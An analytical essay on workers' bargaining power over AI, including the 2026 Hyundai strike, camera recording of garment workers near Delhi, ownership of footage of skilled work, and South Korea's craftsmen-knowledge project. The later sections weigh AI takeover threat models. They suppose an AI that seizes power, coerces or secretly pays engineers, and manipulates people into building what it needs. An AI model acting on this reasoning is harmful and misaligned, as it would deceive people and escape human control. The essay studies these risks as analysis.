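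Hyundai Motor's union struck for a combined 60 hours that summer, including its first full-day strike in ten years. Industry sources estimated the damage at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in lost sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Hyundai itself estimated the damage at more than 1 trillion won, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026).

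The settlement gave workers 4.1% more basic pay, large bonuses and a promise of 500 new technical jobs by 2028. On AI, the two sides agreed only to share information about new projects and, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026), to discuss employment when the company starts new businesses. Of the 31,166 members who voted, out of 39,638 by Choi's count, 61.55% accepted the deal. Hyundai still plans to start using humanoid robots in 2028, first at its plant in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union has no members.

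All three conditions held at Hyundai, yet the union got money rather than a veto over robots. A company can work out what a pay rise will cost, and a veto could cost it far more over the following decades. The union may also have used the robots partly to strengthen its case on pay, or its members may have cared more about bonuses in 2026 than about robots in 2028.

The strike is weak evidence about tacit knowledge, though. People can learn many assembly-line jobs fairly quickly, but South Korean law bars employers from hiring replacements for workers on a lawful strike, so replacement was slow whether or not the work was hard to learn. A government can also withdraw bargaining power that comes from law. Lim (2026) reports in *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves* that the government moved in September to restrict strikes over these issues.

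Chip workers did better on pay. Samsung agreed to set aside about 10.5% of operating profit for special bonuses in its chip division, and its rival SK Hynix had already agreed to 10%, according to Scroll.in. AI companies were desperate for chips, so a stoppage at either firm would have been very expensive. A share of profits keeps paying as long as the worker has a job, so it is a better use of temporary leverage than a single pay rise, but it doesn't help a worker whom a robot has replaced. The union at GM Korea wants some control over automation itself, and in June it asked for a joint say in how the company uses AI (Kwon 2026, *GM Korea union puts brakes on AI adoption, raising productivity concerns*).

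### Who owns a recording of skilled work?

A strike can succeed if most workers join it, but a refusal to be recorded has to be almost unanimous. Suppose 1,000 people can line furnaces, and a developer needs ten of them to demonstrate the work. A strike by 900 would soon leave steelworks in trouble, but if the same 900 refused to wear a camera, the developer could still choose from the other hundred. A technician who alone knows the quirks of one machine has more bargaining power, but that knowledge may be of little use anywhere else.

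In spring 2026, managers at two garment factories near Delhi made workers wear head-mounted cameras for about two weeks. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) describes how tailors prised open the cameras, played the memory cards on their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and conversations. Some managers had told them the footage would train other workers or impress customers. The tailors suspected it was for AI and kept taking the cameras off. One manager said nobody wore a camera for a whole eight-hour shift, which made the footage much less useful.

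The recording then stopped. It is unclear how much the tailors' resistance contributed, because workers in the area were also striking over wages and nobody explained why the trials ended. Recording continued elsewhere. In October, NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) described a packer in southern India, Shoba Kirubakaran, who had worn a camera three times without anyone telling her what it was for.

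Kirubakaran earns $90 a month for nine-hour days, six days a week, or roughly 40 cents an hour. Others in India earn just over two dollars per hour of video they record at home, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). An hour of footage can therefore be worth several times as much as an hour of the work it shows. At the garment factories near Delhi, the workers got a carton of mango drink, while the company behind the cameras offered factory owners free reports on their workers' productivity, including time spent chatting.

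These jobs aren't among the scarce crafts that might hold back a steelworks or a chip plant, but the question of who owns the footage would be the same for a master toolmaker. In most countries, copyright in a film belongs to whoever made it or paid for it, and nobody owns the skill it shows. After being filmed, a toolmaker can still work for anyone, but usually can't stop the film's owner from selling the footage to a robot developer.

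Privacy law may give workers some control, since it often requires consent before a company collects personal data. In India, the main rules on consent don't take effect until mid-2027. Even then, a company that blurs faces and mutes voices might argue that footage of hands isn't personal data. A consent requirement also gives workers little control if they could lose their jobs for refusing.

In South Korea, workers decide collectively whether to allow data collection. According to the OECD's *Seizing the opportunities and managing the risks*, a union can consent on the workers' behalf, and where there is no union, the employer needs the agreement of more than half of them. This makes it harder for an employer to rely on a few willing workers and ignore the rest. But in a plant with 500 workers and no union, 251 packers and drivers could approve the collection of five master toolmakers'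 know-how even if the toolmakers objected.

In April 2026 the South Korean government announced 48 billion won (about $35 million) for 30 projects to turn skilled workers' tacit knowledge into AI models (The Asia Business Daily, *Connecting Master Craftsmanship with AI*). It also plans a national library of data on their know-how. *S. Korea to build national AI library from master craftsmen's know-how* (Hong, 2026) describes plans to encrypt companies' data, but no payment or ownership for the craftsmen. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions supports using AI in manufacturing but complained that the government was pushing the project through without public discussion of job losses, according to SamSearch's *South Korea Invests in AI to Preserve Manufacturing Skills Amid Workforce Retirements*.

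Craftsmen close to retirement may be glad to help, because they have little to lose and may want their skill to survive. Younger craftsmen have much more at stake. Both groups need to settle the terms before recording starts, because once the developer has enough footage, it no longer needs their agreement. A craftsman who wanted a fee for every robot that uses the skill would then have nothing left to withhold.

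### How many people does AI still need?

AI systems depend on human work, which might give humanity as a whole some leverage over them. Ajeya Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI, from mines and power stations to chip plants, and work out how many of the people involved "could drop dead today without affecting the AIs". In the debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. Nobody has done this work, and the answer depends on whether the count includes only direct workers, such as chip plant technicians, or also the farmers and doctors they need.

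Cotra, who studies whether AI could take over the world, thinks it matters greatly whether the AI needs a million people, 10,000 or 1,000. An AI that needs tens of millions has to keep something like a modern society going, with shops, schools and governments, any of which could become a centre of resistance. If it needs a few thousand, it could use people who want to help or people it can threaten.

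Timothy Lee agrees that AI could do without skilled workers long before it can do without people. Lee thinks humans with cameras and earpieces could carry out its instructions, if they were willing, at least a decade before robots could do everything. But he doubts that a few thousand people would be enough, and thinks the number would be in the millions at least. Even if robots did 99% of the work, somebody would have to do the remaining 1% at each mine, telephone pole and crawl space, and these are scattered all over the world.

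Workers' leverage depends on both how many of them AI needs and how many others could take their place. Suppose an AI needs 2,000 workers. If two million people can do the job, more than 99.9% of them would have to refuse before the AI ran short. If only 2,500 can do it, 501 refusals would be enough. Tacit knowledge keeps the number of capable people small, whereas billions could do the work if AI could talk any willing person through it.

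### Would dependence restrain AI?

Lee's story of a chip industry that loses all its staff suggests a hopeful argument. AI runs on chips, chips wear out, and making new ones requires people with unwritten know-how. An AI that wanted to survive and grow would have good reason not to kill those people or wreck the society that supports them until it had learned what they know. If learning it takes many years, humanity has those years to notice that something is wrong and respond.

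The argument is a convincing reason to doubt one kind of disaster, in which an AI kills everyone soon after it becomes able to. It holds only if the AI cares about its own future and correctly judges how much it depends on people. An overconfident AI might attack first and discover later that it can't run a chip plant. The AI might also be able to keep running on existing chips for years. If a tenth of the surviving chips failed each year, about a third would still work after ten years, provided something kept the power on.

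Needing people's know-how may keep an AI from killing them, but it could still rule them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers it plausible that AI could take over and stay in control while still depending on humans for important physical work. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers, yet many rulers governed badly for a long time.

Coercion can get good work out of experts. In the Soviet Union, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and other imprisoned engineers designed a successful bomber while the secret police held them. But when forced labour takes judgement, sabotage is hard to detect. Prisoners whom the Nazis forced to build V-2 rockets sabotaged some of them, and a guard can't easily tell a deliberately bad weld from an honest mistake. An AI with good cameras and sensors would detect more sabotage, but if it could always tell good work from bad, it would already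 know a large part of the craft.

Payment would be simpler. Chip engineers already work for companies whose owners they have never met, and an AI that controlled such a company could keep paying them. Retired ASML engineers reportedly joined China's lithography project even though Western governments were trying to keep that know-how out of the country. Many people would presumably refuse to work for an AI that had openly seized power, but they might not know they were working for an AI. Planned Obsolescence suggests an AI could get people to build what it needed in secret, through manipulation as well as threats. Others might help because they believed the AI would govern better than people do.

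Acting together is the hardest condition for humanity to meet. Hyundai's union had a membership list, a strike vote and one employer to bargain with, and it still took 17 rounds of talks to reach a deal. Eight billion people have none of these. They would first have to agree that an AI was seizing power, which would be hard if it did so gradually. Then they would have to stop work that they depend on themselves. Cutting off electricity would stop the AI, but it would also stop hospitals and water pumps.

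Chipmaking avoids some of these problems because so few organisations control it. If ASML stopped sending spare parts and engineers, chip plants worldwide would begin to have trouble, and a few governments could order it to stop without anyone else's agreement. In practice, those firms and governments hold most of humanity's leverage over AI. They would have to use it before the AI had learned the know-how or gained influence over the people giving the orders. They would also have to trust one another, since a country that stopped making chips would fear that its rivals hadn't.

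### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose their leverage without any AI trying to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need people to work, buy, vote and fight. As AI takes over these roles, each institution has less reason to serve people, and people's loss of influence over one weakens their influence over the others. For example, a company with no employees can lobby for laws that suit it, and a government that gets its taxes from such companies has less reason to refuse.

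Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by analogy with the "resource curse". Some governments that rely on oil revenue invest little in their citizens because they don't need them to be productive. Drago and Laine fear that AI could have the same effect in every country. They also discuss exceptions to the resource curse, such as Norway, which was already a well-run democracy when it found oil.

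Both arguments reverse the hopeful argument about chips. If dependence on people protects them, that protection weakens whenever AI learns another job, even if every company and government is only trying to save money. Slow transfer of craft know-how would delay this, but only for some people. If the few who install, maintain and repair machines were the only workers a government still needed, it could neglect everybody else.

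The longer a craft takes to learn, the more bargaining power its holders have and the fewer people share that power. Others could join them by learning a trade, but only if it is quick to learn, and people in such trades have little leverage.

A few indispensable workers can still protect many others. In late 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike as part of a popular revolt and stopped almost all the country's oil exports, which helped bring down the shah. But skilled workers have often used their position mainly to benefit themselves. Lancashire's watchmakers kept women out of the trade, and the cotton minders kept their assistants, the piecers, poor.
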